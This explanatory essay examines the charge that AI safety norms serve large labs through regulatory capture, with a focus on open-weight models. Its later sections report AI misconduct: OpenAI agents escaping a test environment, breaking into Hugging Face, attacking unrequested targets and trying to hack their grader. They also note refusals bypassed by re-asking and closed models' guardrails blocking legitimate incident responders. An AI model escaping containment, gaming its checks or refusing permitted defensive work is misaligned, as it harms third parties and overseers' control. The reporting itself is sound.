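# The charge that AI safety norms serve large AI companies, and its effect on their moral authority

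## The charge against AI safety norms and where it came from

AI safety norms are shared expectations about how to develop and release artificial intelligence safely, such as testing a powerful model for dangerous abilities before the public can use it. Conscience and peer pressure sustain these norms, and legislatures have begun to write some of them into law. Many of their most prominent advocates lead or work for the large labs, the few companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Since 2023, a loose group of investors, officials, scholars and independent developers (people and organizations that build or modify models outside the large labs) has argued that calls for restraint protect the companies that issue them. They usually call this "regulatory capture".

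A public quarrel in October 2025 contained most of the elements of the dispute. On 13 October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a speech he had given at a conference in Berkeley. He called current AI systems "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" and said he was "deeply afraid". The next day David Sacks, a venture capitalist then serving as the White House's "AI czar", wrote in reply on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

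Clark's speech contains little that a lobbyist could turn into a bill. He urged the public to force AI companies to share economic data, monitor their platforms for harm to mental health and children, and publish details about misaligned systems. He proposed no licence and did not mention open models. A suspicious reader could still find support for the charge in the speech. Clark wrote that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things". He also questioned his opponents' motives, a day before Sacks questioned his, by saying that some people were spending "tremendous amounts of money" to persuade the public that AI is just a tool.

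The attack was more likely a response to Anthropic's support for SB 53, a September 2025 California law that requires AI developers to disclose safety information and protects whistleblowers. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* draws this connection. No other major AI company had publicly backed the bill. Clark called Sacks's post "perplexing". He said Anthropic had supported a state law only because Congress had not acted, and that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could benefit "the entire ecosystem". He compared such rules to the labels on food and medicine. A week later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long statement rebutting what he called "inaccurate claims" about the company's positions, according to Fortune (2025).

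Zeff (2025), in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, wrote that a truly sophisticated strategy would probably not make an enemy of the federal government. That is a fair point about how cunning Anthropic was, but it has no bearing on what SB 53 costs a startup.

### Open models, closed models and restraint

Much of the quarrel is about how developers release their models. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. People can use a closed model only through its developer's service, where the developer can monitor use and withdraw access. Amodei has argued that open-weight models are harder to keep safe, because after release the developer can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. Supporters of open models agree that the developer loses this control but see that as a strength, because no single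 company can then control who uses a model or how. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports both views.

Norms carry so much weight here because releasing a model's weights is permanent. The maker of a closed model who discovers a dangerous flaw can patch the model or cut off the people exploiting it. Once weights are public, copies sit on machines the maker does not control, so the crucial decision comes before release. No authority has jurisdiction over everyone who could make that decision. A California statute does not bind a laboratory in China that has no business in the state, and Axios notes that the federal government has yet to settle detailed safety standards for American models. Restraint across the field therefore depends on people voluntarily withholding models or delaying their release, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it released GPT-2 in stages.

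People are more willing to hold back when they trust those who ask them to. Moral authority here means the power to get others to accept a norm because they think its advocates are right and sincere. A rule has legitimacy when the people bound by it believe that it is proper and that its makers had the right to make it. An independent developer might think Amodei is entirely sincere and still deny that Anthropic should have any say over what other people publish. The same developer might obey a law that an elected legislature passed in the ordinary way, while distrusting every company that lobbied for it.

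### What economists mean by capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends rules or regulators to its own benefit. The economist George Stigler made the classic case for the idea in 1971, arguing that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that he never used the term "regulatory capture" in that article. Third Bit's *Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the US agency overseeing offshore drilling, which, before the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster of 2010, had accepted meals, gifts and some illegal payments from the companies it regulated.

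That agency was too lenient. People who speak of capture in AI mostly mean the reverse, that established companies want strict rules, such as licences, to keep newcomers out. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues cover both by defining capture as a policy outcome that is against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Lobbying that leads to a good law is therefore not capture. In early 2024 they interviewed 17 AI policy experts, none of them then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most of the experts worried that industry influence would produce weak rules or none, but most did not think that American AI policy was already captured. For *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, researchers at the AI Accountability Lab went through 100 articles about European AI legislation and three international AI summits,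 and found 249 cases that fitted known patterns of corporate capture.

Two other ideas from economics explain how strict rules could help a company that has to obey them. Steven Salop and David Scheffman described "raising rivals' costs" in 1983. A firm can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if it raises its competitors' costs more. The competitors cut back or leave the market, prices rise, and the firm gains if the price rises by more than its own cost per unit does. Fixed costs easily have this effect. Suppose a compulsory audit costs $2 million a year for a company of any size. A company with $10 billion in revenue pays 0.02% of it, and a startup with $5 million pays 40%.

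Drug approval rules favor large, established firms, which can bear the cost of proving a medicine safe and effective far better than small innovators can. Conversable Economist (2022) takes this example from the economist Sam Peltzman, along with that of the 2010 American banking reforms, whose compliance costs led many smaller banks to close or sell. Peltzman thinks such rules may weaken competition and still do good on balance. If he is right, proof that an AI rule burdens small developers does not settle whether the rule is bad.

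The other idea comes from *Bootleggers and Baptists*, a 1983 article by Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked on regulation in government. Yandle observed that businesses often want the protection that regulation can provide, and that they tend to get it through an alliance with people who support the regulation on moral grounds. Baptists supported bans on Sunday liquor sales because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers gained from the same bans because their lawful competitors had to close. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, has applied the idea to AI and cast safety advocates as the Baptists. The idea fits AI imperfectly, because Yandle's moralists and profiteers were different people, whereas Anthropic both issues the warnings and sells the product. This is why arguments about Anthropic so quickly become arguments about what its leaders really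 believe.

### Four claims in one word

When critics call AI safety norms a form of capture, they may be making any of four claims:

- The warnings are false. AI does not pose the dangers described, or poses them to a much smaller degree.
- The warnings are insincere. The people who issue them do not believe them, or inflate them for gain.
- The rules favour incumbents, whatever anyone's motive was.
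- The companies have no right to set the rules, even if the rules are good.

None of these claims implies another. A company can repeat a true warning purely for profit, and an honest scientist can be badly wrong. The claims also need different evidence. Tests of what models can do help establish whether the warnings are true. For open-weight models, the argument is usually about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. Sincerity is harder to observe, and the best evidence is probably a costly signal, an act that an insincere company would not be willing to take. Whom a rule favours can be judged from its compliance costs and its coverage threshold, the level of revenue, computing power or capability above which it applies. The right to make rules depends on who drafted them and who had a chance to object.

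In his post, Sacks made at least three of the claims. "Fear-mongering" implies that the danger is exaggerated, "strategy" implies that Anthropic knows it is, and "damaging the startup ecosystem" is a claim about harm to startups. In his remark about thresholds, Clark answered only the claim about startups.

The claim about effects does not depend on accusing anyone of bad faith. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) says that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, while startups and open-source developers would find it much harder. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) makes the scholarly case that rules written for a new technology tend to entrench its established firms. The benefits of a badly designed rule go to a few well-organised companies while the costs are spread thinly over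 everyone else, so those companies have more reason to shape it. Dickinson would rather leave AI to the general law of fraud, contract and injury.

### From the Senate hearing to the Sacks post

The charge took shape around a proposal by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. On 16 May 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that the government might consider licensing and testing requirements for AI models above a capability threshold. When Senator John Kennedy pressed him for specifics, Altman said he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He would also require independent audits and set tests that a model must pass before release, including one for whether it can replicate itself.

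Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) shows that Altman repeatedly tried to spare small developers. He said regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI and Google, and he warned against any burden that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't". He said small developers should still have to follow some rules, since a smaller model can also do great harm. Asked about corporate concentration, he predicted that few companies would be able to build the most advanced models. He saw a danger in this, but also the advantage of having fewer companies to watch.

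Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside Altman, immediately replied that the other obvious danger was regulatory capture, in which "we just keep out the little players". But Marcus also wanted an agency with the power to review models before release, and he told the senators that Altman's sincerity was apparent to someone sitting next to him. Senator Josh Hawley said that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they regulate, and suggested letting injured people sue AI companies instead. Some experts outside the hearing scorned the licensing idea and others applauded it, according to AIwire's *Altman's Suggestion for AI Licenses Draws Mixed Response* (2023).

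That autumn, the worry became an accusation. In September, Mollman's *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI* (2023) reported the complaint from Gurley, a general partner at the venture firm Benchmark. In October, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, warned of regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety. According to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*, he blamed a "superiority complex" in companies that thought only they could develop AI safely. A company could hold that belief sincerely, even if it was arrogant.

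LeCun's post on X of 29 October, which DailyAI reproduces, was harsher. He wrote that Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were "doing massive corporate lobbying" and "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He told the physicist Max Tegmark that Tegmark and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people lobbying for a ban on open research. The alliance he described matches Yandle's almost exactly, with executives as the bootleggers and academics as the Baptists.

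Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and had taught Altman at Stanford, went further in criticizing the companies' motives. According to Business Insider, he told the Australian Financial Review that the biggest technology companies hoped to provoke strict regulation with the "bad idea that AI could make us go extinct". He was claiming both that the warning was false and that the companies promoted it out of self-interest.

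The accusers had interests of their own. Meta was releasing its Llama models openly, Ng ran a fund that builds AI startups, and Gurley was a venture capitalist. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some corporate accusations of regulatory capture for this reason, including LeCun's.

Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* made a more careful version of the case around the time of the British government's AI Safety Summit, at the start of November 2023. It drew more than 1,800 signatures. The statement granted that bad actors can abuse open models, but said that the same is true of proprietary ones and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. It called the idea that only tight proprietary control could prevent large-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst", and warned that hastily adopting the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power. It did not use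 the word "capture" or accuse any company of lying. That restraint may explain why such a wide range of people signed it. They included LeCun, Ng and a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, as well as Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, who both want AI companies to face more regulation.

In 2024 the argument moved to a California bill, SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. In a joint comment with the open-source AI groups EleutherAI and Hugging Face, Mozilla (2024) warned of "serious harms that this bill may do to the open-source ecosystem". The legislature passed the bill in August and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

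Altman's position had changed by the time he returned to the Senate in May 2025. He asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", which Fortune (2025) contrasted with his position in 2023. Critics can read the change as a sign that his earlier alarm was tactical. But the change also fits poorly with the theory that OpenAI needed a licensing regime to hold off competitors, since the company had more of them in 2025 than in 2023.

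In the week of Sacks's post, OpenAI voiced a similar suspicion about its own critics. It had subpoenaed seven nonprofits that had criticised it, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said their opposition to its restructuring "raised transparency questions about who was funding them", Zeff reported. LeCun renewed his accusation in November 2025, after Anthropic described a cyberattack that AI had carried out with almost no human oversight and a US senator called for tougher rules. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* reports his complaint that companies were using questionable studies to frighten the public into accepting rules that would disadvantage open models.

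By July 2026, the month of an open letter on open-weight models, OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about the risks of the most powerful open-weight models. Sacks and other critics said in Axios that such scrutiny could entrench the largest companies, a charge they had been making against Anthropic since the previous autumn. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company, which has an open model, regards open source as part of "democratizing access".

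## The open-weight developers' case that safety rules keep competitors out

People who build or depend on open-weight models have developed the accusation of capture further than anyone else, and many of them think the dangers are real. Konwinski, who co-founded the software company Databricks and the AI search company Perplexity, accepts in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that advanced systems could help people launch cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. He objects to what he calls a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can work on the most capable systems only if a handful of private companies let them.

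Konwinski's example is a policy that let Anthropic silently degrade some of its product's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing model. Anthropic reversed course after researchers protested, but Konwinski still objected: "The problem is that they assumed the decision was theirs to make." His complaint is about who has the right to decide, so it would stand even if everyone at Anthropic were sincere. On safety itself, he argues that medicine and aviation improved because people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes, and he expects a closed field to find fewer of its own.

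### How a safety rule can shut out an open-weight developer

The argument about effects begins with the cost of compliance. In June 2026 Amodei proposed letting the federal government block frontier models, the most capable of their time, if they fail independent safety tests. Eric Miller, a regulatory adviser in Washington, replied in *Anthropic Armageddon* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that only companies as rich as Anthropic could afford such testing, and that a ten-person start-up could not staff the compliance work. He compared the plan to letting the makers of patented drugs design the approval process for generics.

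Testing is a fixed cost, so it does fall hardest on small firms, but the computing is cheap. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs such tests, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one long simulated attack on a corporate network at roughly $85 with either of two Anthropic models. Most of the expense probably comes from building the simulation, paying specialists and waiting for an answer. A government can cover much of that. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a preliminary assessment of a Chinese model one week after its release. If public institutes do the testing, Miller's objection is much weaker, although a small company still has to pay its lawyers and deal with the delay.

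A duty that a developer cannot meet, however much it spends, is a more serious problem. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists developers' inability to recall models or monitor their use among the distinctive properties of open models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that many standard safety protocols assume the developer can restrict access, monitor use or roll back a release. It was written for Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the open-weight GLM models. Even a duty to label AI-generated images is hard to meet, because a company can add a watermark on its own servers, but anyone running the weights at home can remove it.

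A legislature could therefore prohibit open-weight release without mentioning it. AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026) reported that US lawmakers proposed in July 2026 that AI models should have a "kill switch". OpenAI can turn off its own servers, but nobody can turn off a model that strangers have copied, so a kill-switch law that covered open weights would amount to a ban on releasing them. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the White House had earlier considered an order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and took liability for a breach. This part of the argument applies to developers of any size, because neither Meta nor a graduate student could recall a published model.

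But the lack of these controls is also why officials worry about open-weight models. Tse and colleagues conclude that open-weight developers should set more conservative triggers in their pre-release tests, because monitoring and restricted access cannot reduce the risk after release. So Z.AI, which releases open-weight models close to the frontier, has endorsed stricter treatment of open models than of closed ones. The framework applies only to models near the frontier, to spare the rest of the open ecosystem. Z.AI's endorsement makes it hard to dismiss every unequal rule as protectionism.

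The power to block a release raises a different worry, about who can influence the official who holds it. Sacks pressed this point in August 2026, after Amodei had defended Anthropic's approach on X. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that Sacks predicted a regulatory agency would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval", and likened it to the state offices that issue driving licences. A company with many products on sale can wait more easily than one whose only model will be out of date in six months. Large companies also have political connections. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman gave $26 million to a super PAC that supports President Trump, according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). A critic could doubt that an official with wide discretion would treat OpenAI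 and a volunteer project alike, even without believing that the gift bought anything.

Yet Anthropic's money and lawyers did not prevent the administration from using its discretion against the company in June 2026, when it temporarily restricted foreign access to the Fable 5 model. Kahn responds to Sacks that San Francisco regulates its restaurants closely and still has more than 3,000, although he concedes that chains probably comply more easily. His comparison addresses cost but not the argument about control. A duty to recall is unlike a health inspection, which any competent restaurant can pass, because no open-weight developer can satisfy it.

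Fear can also drive customers away from open models without any law. Miller expects commercial users to move to a service such as Anthropic's because nothing else will look as "secure". Axios's sources said the government could similarly use procurement rules, threats of trade sanctions and public pressure to get American companies to drop Chinese models. One called this process "slower and more durable" than a ban. It would also be harder to fight, since a developer cannot appeal a customer's decision to stop using its model. But a security warning has the same effect on sales whether or not the flaw is real, so lost customers alone do not prove regulatory capture.

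### Kimi K3 and the July 2026 letter

These arguments became urgent on 16 July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and said it would publish the weights on 27 July. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (programming the parts of a website that visitors see), at roughly 40% lower cost.

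Sacks had given up his White House title but still co-chaired the president's council of advisers on science and technology. On 17 July he wrote that America was "tying itself in knots" over ideas such as federal approval of new models. He told Axios that the danger was "bureaucratic controls fueled by hysteria, fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture". Two days later he wrote that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition".

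Moonshot's K3 supports part of his case. An American approval process would have bound Moonshot's American rivals without stopping Moonshot, a Beijing laboratory, from publishing the model. But Moonshot caught up with those rivals while no US statute required them to get approval, so K3's success is poor evidence of what such a statute would do.

Sacks was right that parts of the government wanted to act against open models, at least Chinese ones. Axios reported that in 2025 the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese AI labs on its Entity List, a trade blacklist that would effectively cut off American access without a licence. Two security offices had considered a public warning about the labs, and Commerce had circulated draft rules aimed at Chinese open models. Officials who wanted to keep regulation from stifling innovation killed all of these plans, but some of those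 officials had since left, and K3 revived the idea. The most direct evidence for Sacks's accusation comes from a single unnamed source, who said that leading AI labs or their allies approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Brockman told reporters that he had taken no part in any conversation with the administration about banning Chinese open models, but he was speaking only for himself and not for the company.

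By the end of that week, the administration was defending open models in general while threatening sanctions and accusing Moonshot of copying Fable through distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, thought it almost certain that the US would add some Chinese companies to its Entity List. He added that Beijing was apparently considering its own export limits on open-weight models.

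The industry responded on Friday 24 July with a letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Its 25 original signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, the French developer Mistral, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made the letter the subject of his first post on X, which drew more than 11 million views. The independent software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, wrote that Microsoft had shepherded the letter.

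The signatories argue that if anyone can run a good model, companies must compete on chips, cloud services and applications as well as on models. They say customers can use a small, cheap model for routine work, pay frontier prices only for hard problems, keep their data on their own machines and avoid depending on one supplier. On security, they argue that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers, that many outside researchers will find faults a closed company would miss, and that reliance on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". They asked the government to give startups and researchers more computing power, to invest in shared datasets and tests, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

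The signatories also conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". In the text reproduced in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), they acknowledge that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Amodei relies on the same facts, so the disagreement is about the remedy. The signatories argue against prohibition, though Anthropic replied that it had never advocated one. They prefer protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is sensible for a product its maker can recall, but a harm from open weights may become demonstrable only after copies have spread, and the signatories did not explain how their standard would work then.

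Constantin observed on the first day that the three biggest names missing, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, were the companies with the most to gain from a crackdown. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Willison put the total at 235 signatories on 2 August, and a later copy on Microsoft's site lists about 270. That list includes small open developers such as EleutherAI and Nous Research as well as Amazon and Cisco, but not Anthropic. OpenAI's signature is some evidence against Sacks's claim that both leading closed labs wanted the government to eliminate open competition. The evidence is weak, though, because signing did not commit anyone to publish a model or oppose a particular bill.

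The ban the signatories feared had not come by the autumn. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found in mid-October that the government had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. The government was moving towards narrower measures, including procurement bans, roughly the slow pressure that Axios's source had described. Nobody has shown that the letter prevented a ban.

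### Marginal risk

When someone describes what a criminal could do with a downloaded model, open-model advocates usually ask what the criminal could do without it. Kapoor and colleagues turned this question into a method for assessing marginal risk, the risk an open model adds beyond that of closed models and older technology such as web search. Their paper's 25 authors included staff of Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI as well as academics at Princeton and Stanford.

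The method has six steps. An analyst names a specific threat, estimates how large it is without open models, and lists the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the threat, asks how easily society could defend against any added threat, and states the assumptions behind the answer. A study that gets a model to describe a dangerous pathogen completes only part of the method, because a library might supply the same description.

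Kapoor and colleagues surveyed seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, scams, cyberattacks and bioweapons, and found that past studies did not clearly assess marginal risk in most cases. This mostly meant that nobody had measured the risk, though advocates sometimes treat it as a finding that the risk is small. Kapoor and colleagues did think the marginal risk was low in some cases, such as the automated detection of software vulnerabilities, but they warned that the answer would change as models and defences developed.

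That example no longer holds up well. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released with open weights in June 2026, matched closed models released only four to seven months earlier on tests of hacking skill. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The open models' safeguards barely hindered the testers. Another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again. A long simulated attack cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Anthropic's models.

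CAISI (2026) reported that in a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though the simulation had no active defenders. On a separate test, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of software exploit, which the best closed models achieved in about half of the tasks. K3 was therefore well behind the best models at hacking, but it could still take over a small, weakly defended network on its own if someone gave it a way in.

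Whether that makes K3 dangerous depends partly on what it is compared with. OpenAI tested its own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, before releasing it in August 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model on questions about practical biology that could be relevant to weapons. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. gpt-oss-120b therefore added almost nothing to what those two models already offered, but the three together may have added a good deal compared with a world in which such knowledge is available only through monitored services.

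The same reasoning can justify every release in a series that raises risk substantially overall. If each of ten releases raises the risk by 5% over what is already available, each increase looks negligible, but together they raise it by 63%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the general point that small increases in marginal risk can add up to substantial ones. A regulator who considers only the risk added by the latest model will have no reason to refuse any model unless it raises the risk sharply by itself.

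The argument about marginal risk is also in tension with the argument about competition. Open models hold down the large labs' prices to the extent that they are good substitutes for closed ones, but safety advocates fear a good substitute whose safeguards anyone can remove. A week after K3's release, Semafor carried a comment that called its real-world performance "kind of 'meh'" and concluded that it posed no danger to American labs or national security. Sacks had said that K3 was at or near the frontier. Both could be partly right, because a model can be strong at web programming and weaker at hacking. But an advocate who argues in general that open models are as good as closed ones cannot also argue that they are too weak to be dangerous.

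The lag does have some value, because defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before comparable open models arrive. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay from August 2026, similarly argues that a six-month lead would give people time to prepare for AI systems that escape human control, though its author finds human misuse more troubling.

Nobody has a reliable figure for the harm open-weight models could do. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, guesses that openly releasing models that can significantly help amateurs with weapons of mass destruction would cause around 100,000 expected deaths a year. Its author also thinks open weights could reduce the even larger danger of an AI takeover, because safety researchers benefit from them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*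 (2026) still lists the added risk of open models as unclear. The evidence of added risk is now considerably stronger for cyberattacks than it was in 2024, but for biology it is still mostly test scores and judgement.

### What the Hugging Face breach proved

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during a test of their hacking abilities and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The incident gave open-model advocates an example of what they had long said, that closed models are not automatically safe. Three days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, the letter's signatories wrote that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect".

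The defenders' experience helped the open-weight developers' case more. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial closed models, but their guardrails blocked the requests because, in the company's words, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". It switched to GLM-5.2 running on its own machines, and that worked. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, found it infuriating that a company under attack from OpenAI's models could not use those models for help. He thought restrictions meant to make people safer might be having the opposite effect. Nvidia made the same argument when it launched its Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July, saying that defenders who cannot run advanced AI themselves lose speed "at exactly the moment speed matters most".

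This is good evidence that refusals have drawbacks and that an open model can be useful in an emergency. It does not show that openness favours defenders overall, because people who attack hospitals or banks can also download GLM-5.2. A failure at a closed lab also does not show that open release is safer. OpenAI was running its models with some refusals reduced, and anyone could have tried to do the same if the weights had been public. Axios presented the breach as a real-world test of Amodei's argument that people cannot control a powerful model once its weights are released.

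One of the models involved was not yet public, so a rule that applies only at release would not have covered the test. This supports the complaint that lawmakers focus on open release and neglect what large labs do internally. It is also a reason to regulate those labs more, which few of the letter's signatories were asking for. Kahn reported that OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after the incident.

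Closed companies could solve Hugging Face's immediate problem by loosening restrictions for vetted defenders. OpenAI's spokesperson told Axios that the company wanted a national framework that would help get the most powerful tools to defenders. But someone would have to decide who counts as a defender, which is the permission system Konwinski objects to. A small project might also wait a long time for approval.

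The signatories rely heavily on a comparison with open-source software, which public scrutiny has often made more secure. The comparison is weaker than it looks. People who run a flawed program are usually the ones it endangers, so they have a reason to install the repair. But a model's dangerous ability endangers other people, and someone who wants to misuse it will keep the old version. Tse and colleagues add that even well-meaning developers may not adopt an updated model, so a flaw in a popular one can persist in many products. Researchers need to measure whether openness helps defenders more than attackers, and the answer may differ between hacking and biology, because defenders can patch software but not the human body.

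### Who gains from cheap models

Many of the letter's signatories would profit from the policy they recommended. Nvidia sells the chips on which most AI runs and, as Axios notes, benefits from every additional model that creates demand for them. The chief executives of Microsoft and Palantir had publicly argued that open models running in customers' own data centres would help control AI costs, according to AsiaOne. Meta has built its releases around open weights for years. A company gains when the products people use alongside its own become cheap, and people use chips, cloud services and business software alongside AI models. If open weights turn models into a commodity, much of the profit that OpenAI and Anthropic hoped for will go to companies that are at least as large.

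The letter's argument about concentrated power is therefore incomplete. The signatories warned against leaving critical technology "in the hands of a few providers". They presented chips and cloud services as markets that open weights would make more competitive, but did not discuss how concentrated those markets already are. Kapoor and colleagues expected open weights to increase competition in downstream markets, where companies build products on top of existing models. That helps a startup that makes legal or medical software much more than a newcomer that wants to train a frontier model, because the newcomer still has to buy computing power, quite possibly from two of the signatories.

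Joe Lonsdale's financial interests are harder to interpret. He co-founded Palantir, an original signatory, and has also invested in Anthropic. At a Reuters event in Austin in September 2026, he said that what OpenAI and Anthropic were pushing was "very dangerous" and that "we don't want an oligopoly that controls all of our policy". Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* reports that he objected mainly to people close to the two companies who fund groups campaigning for stricter rules. He granted that safety "is a real thing" and said he was proud of his Anthropic investment. Strict rules that entrenched Anthropic would presumably raise the value of his shares, so his criticism is somewhat more persuasive than Nvidia's. It is still an opinion about a policy's likely effects, and he named no rule that had shut anyone out.

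Some people with little commercial stake share this worry. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a researcher who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". He values them because scientists can modify and study them more freely than closed models. American alternatives were limited in July 2026, so restrictions on Chinese models would have hurt university groups quickly.

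## The case for rules that AI companies do not write

Many people who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture want more regulation. Timothy Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, called President Trump a fool for saying AI needed no regulation, then told readers not to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

David Sacks and the open-weight developers expect capture to produce strict rules that only a rich company can satisfy. Critics like Noah tend to expect weak rules, which would leave the large labs much as they are and make it harder to pass anything better. Sacks also worries about officials who can delay a model's release. The critics who want regulation worry more about a few private companies that nobody outside can overrule, and would give officials the power to overrule them.

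A law that required long annual reports and prohibited nothing would deserve both complaints, because it would be expensive for a ten-person company and barely affect a large lab. Some people also belong to both camps, including Joy Buolamwini and Amba Kak, who signed Mozilla's statement. But the camps disagree about how easily a government should be able to stop a release.

### Evidence that companies weaken the rules

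Many specialists fear weak rules, including most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed. Abeba Birhane and her co-authors tried to document the problem in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a paper for FAccT 2026, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. They searched 100 news articles for 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 cases.

A sample like this can show that companies use a wide range of methods and give other researchers specific episodes to check, but it cannot show how often lobbying works. Journalists write about influence when it makes a story, and few would report a meeting at which an official ignored the company. The sample also misses lobbying that no reporter discovered, so the count could just as easily be too low as too high. And a report that a company pressed for a change rarely establishes that the law changed as a result or that the public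 lost by it, both of which Wei and colleagues' definition of capture requires. To show both, someone would have to follow particular clauses from a company's request to the final text and work out what legislators would otherwise have done.

Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that companies have a less visible kind of influence, because technology they present as protective can also help them avoid or shape the law. For example, a company that encrypts data or replaces it with synthetic data may be able to avoid existing regulation. Safety practices such as evaluations and alignment techniques (methods for making a model behave as intended) can influence future laws by steering regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. Yew and Judge include open-source releases among these practices, so their argument applies to Meta as well as Anthropic.

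The argument does not depend on anyone's bad faith, which also makes it hard to refute. Almost any safety measure a company adopts voluntarily could count as an attempt to head off legislation. A fairer test is how the company responds when legislators consider making the measure compulsory. Anthropic faced roughly that test in the autumn of 2026.

### Amodei's plan to slow down

In September 2026, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, Amodei was alarmed by the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to and tried to hack the system that graded them. He worried that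 within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

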